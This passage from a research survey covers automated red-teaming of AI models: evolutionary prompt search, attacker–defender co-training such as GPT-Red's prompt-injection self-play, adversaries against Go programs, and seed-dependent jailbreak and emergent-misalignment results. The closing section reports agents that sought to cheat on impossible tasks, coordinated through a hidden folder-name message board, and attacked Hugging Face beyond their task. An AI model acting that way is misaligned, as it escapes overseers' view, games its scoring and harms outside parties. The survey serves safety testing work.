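| Implication | Chain | 2 | 0.80 |
| Embedding | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
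| None | No species | – | 0.60 |

The chain rule looks better, but runs varied too much to establish this. The 95% interval for its advantage was −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.32 with implication. The number of species predicted results poorly, since the search with two species did as well as the one with 55. In every version, the top prompts became more alike as the search went on, and neither grouping rule consistently slowed this.

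The choice of distance affected which attacks survived. On a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts, the chain rule put 1.7% of grouped prompts in a species about another topic when it used embeddings, and 80.6% when it used implication. In the searches, the embedding version ended with 21 species whose best prompt scored above 0.9, covering 20 topics. The implication version had 70 ungrouped prompts scoring above 0.9, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from one starting prompt about breaking into databases.

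All three studies used one small target model and graded scores, so none tested whether species help when almost every candidate scores zero.

### What a tester has to supply

The methods differ in what a tester must specify before the search starts.

| Method | Goal | Descriptors | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | An exact target response | No | No |
| Ordinary evolutionary search | A score | No | No |
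| MAP-Elites | A score | Yes | No |
| Speciation | A score | No | Yes |
| Curiosity-driven training | A score | No | Yes |
| Novelty search | Only a test for success | No | Yes |

Novelty search assumes the least, but its distance measure still depends on assumptions about which differences in behavior matter. When Lehman and Stanley recorded a robot's behavior in the hard maze only as its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Robots in opposite corners could be equally far from the goal, so the search treated them as the same and lost useful starting points.

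Coarse records did much less harm. With the maze divided into just 16 squares, novelty search took about three times as long but still usually succeeded. Adding detail made little difference, even when the record contained 200 positions along the robot's path. Novelty search kept working because robots in very different places still counted as different.

### When wording hides behavior

Prompts have the same problem, because a small change in wording can produce a large change in behavior. ToxSearch-S tries to allow for this by including the response in its distance:

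distance = 0.7 × difference between prompts + 0.3 × difference between responses

The second term compares the eight Perspective scores and ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose two prompts differ by one unimportant word, so the first term is almost zero. One gets a harmless response with a toxicity score of 0, and the other gets a response with a toxicity score of 1 and the same other seven scores. The second term is then 1/√8, or about 0.35, which makes the total distance about 0.11. This is below the threshold of 0.25, so both prompts belong to the same species. At least six of the eight scores would have to jump from 0 to 1 to separate them.

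The search would not detect a failure that Perspective doesn't measure. If a third prompt made the model reveal a password in polite language, the response would score about the same as a refusal. The search would treat the prompt as a weak version of its neighbors and might discard it when the species filled up.

With agents, identical prompts can lead to very different behavior. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, the prompt said there was no internet access even when someone had left the connection open. The distance between the prompts for an isolated exercise and a misconfigured one would therefore be zero, although Claude could reach a real company's systems only in the misconfigured one. Comparing the text of Claude's commands might not help much, since Claude could use the same hacking tools in both cases and change only the address.

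A tester could instead compare runs by the machines the agent contacted. The first run to reach an outside company would then count as novel, and novelty search would probably keep it even if the judge had no rule against such contact. But the first download from a harmless website would also count as novel, so someone would have to read the archive to tell the two apart.

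## Adversarial populations

Most of the searches described so far attack a fixed target model. But a developer who finds failures will train the model to avoid them, so the next search faces a different target. Co-training combines search and training by having an attacker and a target model, usually called the defender, learn at the same time. The attacker gets a reward when the defender fails, and the defender gets one when it resists, so each should push the other to improve. However, a single pair often stops learning anything useful, and researchers have tried to prevent this by using a population of attackers, defenders, or both.

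### How a single pair goes wrong

One problem is overfitting, in which each side learns to beat its particular opponent and little else. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north. It keeps pushing when the wind stops, so it may fall, and a new adversary that blows from the south can easily topple it.

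An attacker and defender trained as a pair can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the defender learns only from the latest attacks. The attacker uses role play, so the defender learns to refuse role play. The attacker switches to misspelled requests, and the defender learns to refuse those but loses its resistance to role play. The attacker then switches back. Each side repeatedly beats its current opponent, but neither is better than when it started. Vinitsky and colleagues cite a 1964 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley that describes such cycles in a variant of rock paper scissors.

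In this example, the cycle continues because the defender forgets. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, define a measure of forgetting. Take the attacks x that worked on the defender at an earlier step t₀, and write pₜ(x) for the elicitation probability of attack x at step t. Then

F(t₀, t) = average over x of [pₜ(x) − pₜ₀(x)]

A positive value means that the old attacks work better now than they did at t₀. This is a lenient test. If an attack's success rate was 60% at t₀, fell to 5% after training and later rose back to 60%, F is zero, even though the defender has lost everything it learned about that attack.

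Co-training can even weaken the attacker. Yu and colleagues compared attackers from an earlier co-training method, MAGIC, with attackers from their own method, DACE. The table shows the share of 600 harmful requests for which each attacker got a harmful response, first from four models it had not trained against and then from its own defender.

| Attacker | Four unfamiliar models (average) | Its own defender |
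|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | – |
| MAGIC, 150 steps | 44% | 8% |
| MAGIC, 300 steps | 14% | 4% |
| DACE, 150 steps | 63% | 5% |
| DACE, 300 steps | 68% | 5% |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker did worse on every unfamiliar model than an attacker with no training. The last column does not show this, because both attackers almost always fail against their own defenders. A developer who watched only the co-training loop would see a very low attack success rate in both cases and could not tell whether the defender had become strong or the attacker had become ineffective.

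### What a population is meant to change

A defender that faces several attackers stays exposed to the others if it specializes against one. Using several defenders also reduces what an attacker gains from a trick that works on only one of them. A developer can also keep old attacks or old opponents in use, so the defender is less likely to forget them. Developers of game-playing programs have used populations for years. Vinitsky and colleagues mention AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. Its training included a population of "exploiter" agents that played against the main agent to expose its weaknesses.

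*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (Raj and Deb, 2026) proposes evolving populations of both attacks and defenders, using a method from military simulations. An attack's fitness combines its results against every defender, so it can't score well by beating only one. One population evolves for a few generations while the other stays fixed, and then they switch. Attacks also have to be hard to detect, and defenders have to avoid refusing harmless requests. Raj and Deb have not tried this on language models, where it would be expensive. With 50 attacks and 50 defenders, each generation would take 2,500 matches, each needing at least one model call.

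Combining results across opponents can also hide rare failures. Suppose one attack always breaks one of 20 defenders and never breaks the others, while a second attack works 10% of the time on each of them. If fitness is the average success rate, the first attack scores 5% and the second 10%, so selection would favor the second and discard the first. But the tester needs the first attack if the defender it always breaks is the model about to be released.

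### Populations of adversaries in robot control

Vinitsky and colleagues tested adversary populations on three simulated robots called Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant. An adversary could add its own commands to the robot's, at up to a quarter of their maximum strength. In the baseline, the robot trained with a single adversary. In the population version, each practice run used one adversary picked at random from a group of three or five. The training goal was

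max over θ, min over φ₁ … φₙ, of (1/n) × Σ R(θ, φᵢ)

Here, θ is the weights of the robot's controller, φᵢ is the weights of adversary i, and R is the robot's expected total reward against that adversary. Each adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's, and each adversary learned only from its own runs. Adversaries got no reward for differing from each other, so the team relied on random starting weights and the randomness of training to make them differ.

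To check for overfitting, the team repeated the training with different random seeds and swapped the adversaries between runs. A robot trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs. Robots trained with three did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs.

The team acknowledges that this could simply mean the three adversaries were weaker, so it also tested the robots without adversaries, on eight tasks in which some parts of the body had unusually high friction and others unusually low. The table shows the average reward over ten training runs. Higher is better, but the scales differ between robots. In domain randomization, the designer chooses a range of conditions, here different masses and frictions, and the robot practices across all of them.

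| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against the best population beat training against a single adversary by 75% on Hopper, 13% on Half-Cheetah and 2% on Ant. Every version used the same total number of simulation steps, so extra training does not explain the gains. On a separate set of tasks with altered mass and friction, Hopper scored 1,182 with no adversary, 1,094 with one and 2,039 with three.

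The team tried populations of up to eleven adversaries on Hopper, and performance on the eight tasks peaked at three. Performance may have declined after that because each adversary in a larger population gets less training, but the team did not test this. It also had no firm explanation for why populations help.

Domain randomization did best on Hopper and Ant, but on Half-Cheetah it did much worse than ordinary training. The robot had learned to do well at low friction, which made it perform worse at other levels. When the team chose a different range of frictions, domain randomization became the best method for Half-Cheetah too. The method's success depended on the designer's choice of conditions, much as a MAP-Elites search depends on the choice of descriptors.

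Training on the average over all adversaries can hide a severe weakness. Suppose one controller earns 1,000 points against each of nine adversaries and none against a tenth, while another earns 850 against each of the ten. The first averages 900, so training favors it even though it fails completely against one adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the controller on its average reward against only the few adversaries that hurt it most, and reports that this produces more robust controllers.

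Their theory also shows that a population of fixed, randomly chosen adversaries is unlikely to find rare weaknesses unless it is very large. If one random adversary in a million is almost as harmful as the worst possible one, then by the rule of three, a population needs about three million members for a 95% chance of including such an adversary. The team therefore lets its adversaries learn, so each can move toward a weakness that its starting weights did not expose.

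### Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies co-training to language models with a method called Self-RedTeam. One model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as an attack, then answers that attack as the defender. A judge scores the exchange, and the model learns from both roles. The experiment has no population, but it shows what an opponent that keeps adapting can achieve without one.

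Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always refuse, which earns a reward of zero, so at equilibrium no attack can push its reward below zero. They interpret this as a guarantee of safe responses to every prompt. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and the guarantee depends on the judge being right. If the model samples its responses, the guarantee would also apply only to the average reward. If responses to a prompt earn 0.5 on 999,999 tries and −1 on the millionth, the average is still about 0.5, so a rare catastrophic response would not violate the guarantee.

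In the experiments, the self-play attacker's prompts were 21.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker with the fixed defender settled into a few patterns, such as repeated requests for disinformation campaigns. By the end, about half of its rewrites had turned a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse, because changing the task raised its score.

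Self-play against a changing attacker also produced a better defender on most tests. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded against it 24.0% of the time, compared with 43.2% for a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. The difference was much smaller on DAN, another jailbreak set (39.6% versus 45.2%). Part of the improvement came from refusing more often. The self-play model complied with 80.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 89.4% for the other model. All the experiments used one small Llama model and single-turn conversations.

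*Active Attacks* (2025) also changes the target during the search, by periodically retraining it on the attacks collected so far. Familiar attacks then earn less reward, which pushes the attacker toward weaknesses it has not tried. In a cross-attack comparison with GFlowNets, the method raised the success rate from 0.07% to 31.28% with 6% more computation. But changing the target does not always prevent narrowing, since Tava measured narrowing in co-trained attackers too.

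### Replaying old attacks

DACE is designed to prevent both narrowing and forgetting. It sorts attacks into a grid of 12 risk categories and 10 styles, and the attacker earns extra reward for attacks in cells that rarely appear in the archive. A failed attack still earns half of this bonus, whereas most of the diversity rewards in earlier sections gave almost nothing for a novel attack that was far from succeeding.

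In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacker used 88% of the cells and MAGIC's used 46%. Yu and colleagues also report entropy, a measure of how evenly attacks spread over the cells, which was 3.46 for DACE and 3.38 for MAGIC out of a possible 4.79. These are about the values they would have if DACE's attacker had divided its attacks equally among 32 cells and MAGIC's among 29. Many of the additional cells DACE's attacker used must therefore have held very few attacks, and the difference in coverage makes it look more varied than it was. The two methods also gave their attackers different preparatory training, which may account for part of DACE's higher success rate on unfamiliar models.

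To limit forgetting, DACE stores successful attacks and mixes them into the defender's later training. For an attack with s recorded successes and f failures, the estimated chance that it still works is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack starts with one success, so its estimated success rate is 2/3. DACE favors attacks with high estimates but sometimes retries uncertain ones, and it gradually discounts old results because the defender keeps changing. It deletes an attack only if the attack has more than two recorded results and an estimate below 0.45. Earlier attackers had success rates of at most 1.88% against defenders from later rounds.

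The deletion rule suits attacks that work often, but it would lose most rare failures. Suppose an attack with a 1% elicitation probability enters the pool after one success. It has a 98% chance of failing its next two replays, which would lower its estimate to 0.4 and lead DACE to delete it. The defender would train on that attack a few times at most before losing the record of a real failure.

Resistance to old attacks extended only partly to new kinds. DACE trains on single prompts, so Yu and colleagues tested its defender on attacks that spread their purpose over several turns of conversation. They counted an attack as successful if any of ten strategies worked for the request. The success rate fell from 94.9% before training to 79.1% after it, compared with 85.4% against MAGIC's defender.

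### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is by far the largest published example of adversarial co-training. It is an attacker model that started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026, *GPT-Red*). OpenAI trained it with about as much compute as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red specializes in prompt injection, including indirect attacks that reach an agent through a web page or file and direct attacks in chat messages meant to override higher-priority instructions.

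Each round of the self-play loop has these steps:

1. The system picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one defender from a population.
2. It chooses a place where a real attacker could insert text and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender. It sees how the defender responds and can revise its draft many times before submitting a final version.
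4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not control. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The defender encounters the submitted attack in the middle of its task and carries on.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
7. Both models learn from the result.

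Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender, old or new, so there was little sign of cycling. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to collapse onto a few strategies.

In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often used only a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. Adding many defenders with different strengths encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. To demonstrate this, the team trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted them to individual models. Such adaptation helps find failures specific to one model, which Raj and Deb's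 combined fitness would tend to discard. However, the team gives no figures for how much diversity the population added over the one-defender runs.

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares GPT-Red with human testers attacking GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public prompt injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, which differed from those in its training, and the humans succeeded in 13%. The paper describes the same comparison in terms of average success rates, so the 13% is probably for a typical human attempt rather than for all the contestants combined. Part of GPT-Red's advantage came from practicing on the target. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as humans when it had to write a single attack unaided, and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of tests.

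Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it does not cover. The self-play loop supplies the scenario, the insertion point and the goal, and GPT-Red only has to find a way to reach that goal. It can discover an unexpected way to steal data, but like OpenART, it finds only triggered failures of kinds that someone has listed.

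OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, which then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

GPT-5.6 did much worse on the hardest indirect injections. The team had trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some whole datasets and all of agentic coding. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These results are compatible with the 0.05% rate because that rate covers all of GPT-Red's attempts at direct injection, while the indirect tests include attacks chosen for their strength and kinds of task left out of GPT-5.6's injection training. Some test cases also have wrong or ambiguous labels, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%.

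Results on other tests were better. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time, and none of the saved human attacks from the contest worked. But people had written those attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5. It could test drafts on GPT-5.6, but it had not been trained on the results.

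### KataGo and the newly trained adversary

A program that beats every opponent it has met can still lose to one that trains specifically against it. The program KataGo learned the board game Go mainly by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes adversaries trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

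The adversaries played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo by leading it into positions where it misjudged whether a large group of its stones was safe. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the attack also worked on other strong Go programs. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but its opponents in those games had all learned to play Go well, so they were unlikely to create such positions.

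Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training, but a new adversary beat the updated program in 91% of games. The researchers then alternated between training adversaries and training KataGo to resist them for nine rounds, and another new adversary beat the resulting program in 81% of games. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, which lost 78% of games to an adversary. Some of the defenses stopped the earlier attacks, but all of them lost most games to adversaries trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one.

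The second defense is the closest to GPT-Red's method, since it also trains an attacker and a defender in turn. OpenAI used a more varied population of defenders and far more kinds of task, so the Go defense's failure doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 has a similar weakness. But Go should have been the easier case, because it has fixed rules and error-free scoring, while a language model faces an open-ended range of inputs. The Go results are a strong reason to treat a low failure rate against familiar attackers as provisional until someone has trained a new attacker against the finished model.

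### Several attackers or one

No 2026 study appears to have compared a population of language-model attackers with a single attacker at equal compute. GPT-Red was one attacker with many defenders. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also used one attacker, trained together with a defender and a judge. The attacker's reward summed its results against several models from different families, which favors attacks that work on many of them. Its success rate rose from 22% to 68% against Qwen3-8B and from 13% to 32% against a DeepSeek model. These gains show that the attacker learned, but they don't measure what a second attacker would have added.

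Earlier work comes closer to showing whether a larger population of attackers helps. QDRT (2025) divided attack styles among four attackers and beat single attackers given the same number of evaluations, but it also changed the reward and added an archive. Vinitsky and colleagues tested the effect of population size alone, with the number of steps fixed, but only for robots. Their results ranged from a large gain to almost none.

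For rare failures, more attackers would help only if they searched in different places. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million attempts, whatever style the attacker uses. One attacker with a million attempts has a 63% chance of finding it, and so do ten attackers together with 100,000 attempts each. Now suppose the failure occurs only with one of ten styles, once in 100,000 attempts, and each attacker keeps to a single style. A lone attacker that picks its style at random has about a 10% chance of finding the failure, because it will probably spend all million attempts on the wrong style. Ten attackers that each use a different style still have a 63% chance together. If all ten drift toward the same style, their chance falls to about 10%.

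## Testing many models or copies instead of one

The searches described so far build populations of inputs, attackers or practice opponents. A tester can also build a population from the systems under test, such as earlier versions of the model, models from repeated training runs, or many copies of one model working at the same time. Testing such a group may reveal a failure that testing a single finished model would miss, but how much it reveals depends on how alike the members are.

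### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues built a fall predictor for their humanoid robot using data from earlier versions of the robot, which fell more often. For each training episode, they recorded the starting position, how far training had progressed and whether the robot fell. They then trained a neural network on these records to estimate the chance of a fall from any starting position.

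To test the final robot, the team drew a batch of random starting positions and ran the robot only from the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall. If the robot stayed up, they drew a new batch. This keeps the search from using all its test runs on one position whose risk the predictor overestimates. The team used the same method on a simulated car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was any collision with a wall.

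The table shows how many episodes each method needed, on average, to find one failure. The team tested five agents in each setting, and the figures are medians except in the last column.

| Setting | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving | Range of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold | 65 to 250 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold | 2,100 to 3,800 |

In the humanoid case, random testing would have taken about 77 hours to find a fall. Finding one with the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

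The robot fell in about 3% of the episodes the predictor chose (one in 33), compared with about 0.001% of random ones. Its failures were concentrated in a small set of starting positions, which is when a search over inputs works best.

A simpler use of the same records did much worse. The team reran each final robot from every position that had caused a fall during training, starting with the most recent. Finding a fall took a median of 10,000 episodes. One of the five robots had learned to handle all the old positions and never fell from them, though it could still fall from others. The predictor did better because it could identify dangerous positions that no earlier version had started from.

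### A worked example

Uesato and colleagues explain the method with an idealized case, in which the chance of failure is a product of two numbers:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here, x is the starting position, θ is the version of the robot, g is the danger of the position, and h is the fragility of the version.

Suppose one starting position in 1,000 is dangerous and the robot never falls from the others. From a dangerous position, an early version falls 50% of the time and the final version 0.5% of the time. With random starting positions, the early version falls about once in 2,000 episodes and the final version about once in 200,000. If the predictor needs 50 falls to learn which positions are dangerous, collecting them takes about 100,000 episodes with the early version and about 10 million with the final version. Testing the final version only from the dangerous positions then produces a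 fall about once in 200 episodes.

The predictor can be badly wrong about h without harming the search. If it puts the final version's chance of falling from a dangerous position at 20% instead of 0.5%, it still ranks the positions in the same order, so the tester runs the same episodes.

### When relatives fail differently

Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, and the method relies on the versions failing in related ways. If the final robot falls from a position that every earlier version handled well, the predictor will rank that position near the bottom, so the search will test it less often than random testing would.

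This is a serious concern for language models, because some failures require skill. A model that is bad at hacking can't break into a company's servers, so its record would give a predictor no successful break-ins to learn from. A tester could count attempted break-ins instead, but a weak model may attempt them in different situations than a strong one would.

A tester can also alter a copy of the finished model to make a rare behavior common. Xun and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. They chose behaviors that a simple text search can detect, such as profanity. The original model showed these behaviors at rates ranging from one in ten responses to one in 100,000. An altered copy had to show the behavior in at least 10% of its responses. The team then checked how closely those responses matched examples of the behavior among a billion responses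 from the original model.

It is fairly easy to make a copy that fails often, but much harder to get it to fail in the same way as the original. Copies altered by a system prompt, or by a vector added to the model's internal activations, took little computation to make but matched the original poorly, and more computation stopped helping. Fine-tuning a copy on real examples of the behavior worked better with a large compute budget, but it overtook the other methods only after about a million model runs. Most of the computation goes into collecting the examples. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 responses, collecting 50 examples takes about five million responses.

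### Models that differ only in their random seed

Training a model involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the training examples. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds usually do equally well on standard tests, but they can behave very differently on unusual inputs.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The team then tested the copies on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object trade places. "The doctor visited the lawyer"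 does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but many copies answered that it did. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

The copies gave fairly consistent results on five of the six main categories in the second test. The large differences came from the sixth, which contains sentence pairs that share the same words but have different meanings. A copy could do well on the training data without learning the right rule for these pairs.

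D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Random choices then decide which of these models the developer gets. The team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on ordinary images also poorly predicted its score on distorted ones, so a developer could not have used the standard test to pick the most robust classifier.

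Pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, also gives different results with different random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds agree more about common words than about rare ones. Larger models came to agree faster late in training, while the smaller ones never did.

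Occasionally a whole training run goes wrong. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small language models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, partly to identify such outliers. At the largest size, two of the nine runs had sudden jumps in their training loss. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that those two models' predictions also differed from the others' by much more than usual. A developer would probably notice a jump in the training loss. The differences that McCoy and D'Amour found are harder to catch because they don't show up in the standard results.

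### Which jailbreaks carry over

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how well a red-teaming result on one model predicts the result on another. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave two copies of each model the same safety training with different seeds. This produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the team compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal across the models.

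| What two models share | Correlation between their results | Same attack template works best | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% |
| Only the same pretraining data | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | – | 58.7% |

Each of the 91 templates disguises a harmful request in a different way, and a prompt counts as reliably breaking a model if it works at least 90% of the time. Two models from separate runs on the same data were almost as different as two models trained on different data. Reusing the seed hardly made models more alike. When the team repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the correlation was only 0.844, apparently because tiny differences in how the processors carry out calculations build up over a run.

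Strong attacks still carried over fairly well. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another training run on the same data. Much of this agreement comes from templates that work on almost any model and requests that almost any model answers. When Chang and colleagues removed these two shared effects from a set of 1,212 prompts, the difference in correlation between same-run and separate-run pairs grew from 0.21 to 0.53. The remaining failures depend on particular combinations of template and request and are much more specific to one training run. Rare failures may be more like these than like a jailbreak that works on almost any model.

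The automatic judge in this study often mislabeled refusals as failures. Its average failure rate fell from 53% to 28% after a check of its labels. But when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, the difference between same-run and separate-run pairs remained. It is unclear whether the result holds for the largest models. The difference was somewhat smaller at a billion parameters than at 150 or 300 million, and Fehlauer's results also suggest that larger models may vary less.

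### Emergent misalignment from one seed to another

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. The best-known example is a model that is trained to write insecure code and then generates text expressing a wish to harm people.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for this in 12 open models. They trained each on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two seeds. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what they would do after a betrayal, and a judge model rated each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

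| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Two models showed the effect with both seeds, three with only one, and the rest with neither. Llama-3.1-70B showed it only with the second seed, so a developer who tried only the first would have cleared the model. However, Llama's 0.99 did not count as significant while Qwen3-235B's nearly equal 1.02 did, so part of the disagreement comes from where the significance threshold fell. Two seeds are also too few to measure how much the effect varies.

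Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow training task, looking for models that had learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no strong examples. This doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because the experiment changed the schedule instead of just the seed, but it suggests that some training data pushes most runs toward the same failure.

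*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior across eight models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misbehavior often misbehaved in very different ways, so two models with the same misalignment score may still need separate testing.

Emergent misalignment is also a difficult case for Uesato's method, because it appeared late in training, whereas Uesato's earlier robots were more fragile than the final one. With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and still showed no significant misalignment. A predictor trained only on versions up to that point would have had almost no failures to learn from. Smaller models would not have helped either, since both models that showed the effect consistently had more than 200 billion parameters.

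### Testing one model and releasing another

A developer may test one version of a model and then release a slightly different one, perhaps after more fine-tuning. Chang's results suggest that most jailbreak findings will carry over if both versions come from the same pretraining run and get the same kind of safety training. If the developer repeats the pretraining, the new model needs its own red-teaming, even if the data is identical. The misalignment results show that further training can also make a test out of date. The last Qwen3-235B checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a clean test at step 12 would soon have been out of date in one run but not in the other.

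When a test finds no failures, the rule of three limits the estimated failure rate only for the model tested. If a developer wants to know how often a training recipe produces a dangerous model, each trained model counts as one trial, however many prompts it answers. If a developer trains ten models and a perfect test finds nothing wrong with any of them, the share of dangerous models the recipe produces could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten models in a row would be safe 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

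Training even ten large models is rarely practical. Chang and colleagues mention an earlier project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each. Repeating only the safety training takes much less compute than pretraining each model separately, but it produces a less varied population, whose models fail on nearly the same prompts.

Existing sibling models can still supply useful test inputs. A prompt that breaks one of them is worth trying on the model the developer plans to release, and Chang's figures suggest that many such prompts will break it too. A prompt's failure on every sibling is weaker evidence, since the prompt may still break the released model.

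A developer with many versions of a model can also choose among them. Uesato and colleagues used the predictor to estimate failure rates, and could pick one of their 50 robot versions that was over three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

### Copies running together

Testing models one at a time also misses how they affect each other. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

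Each agent had to break into a target program using a specified flaw and retrieve secret text. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they shared a server for installing software. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given one of these searched the server for ways to cheat. They found that they could create folders on it and that other agents could read the folder names. One agent used a folder name to ask for help, and others replied.

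About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to generate the secret text, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. Most of the attackers METR examined were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

The attack spread quickly once it began to succeed. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the internet and posted them. Early the next day, the same agent discovered how to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, and another posted instructions for repeating it. Participation among agents already active on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, another agent became able to run its own code on the servers.

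About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What separate tests would have missed

Giving a single agent an impossible task might have revealed some of the problem. Agents looked for ways to cheat before they found the message board, and many noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

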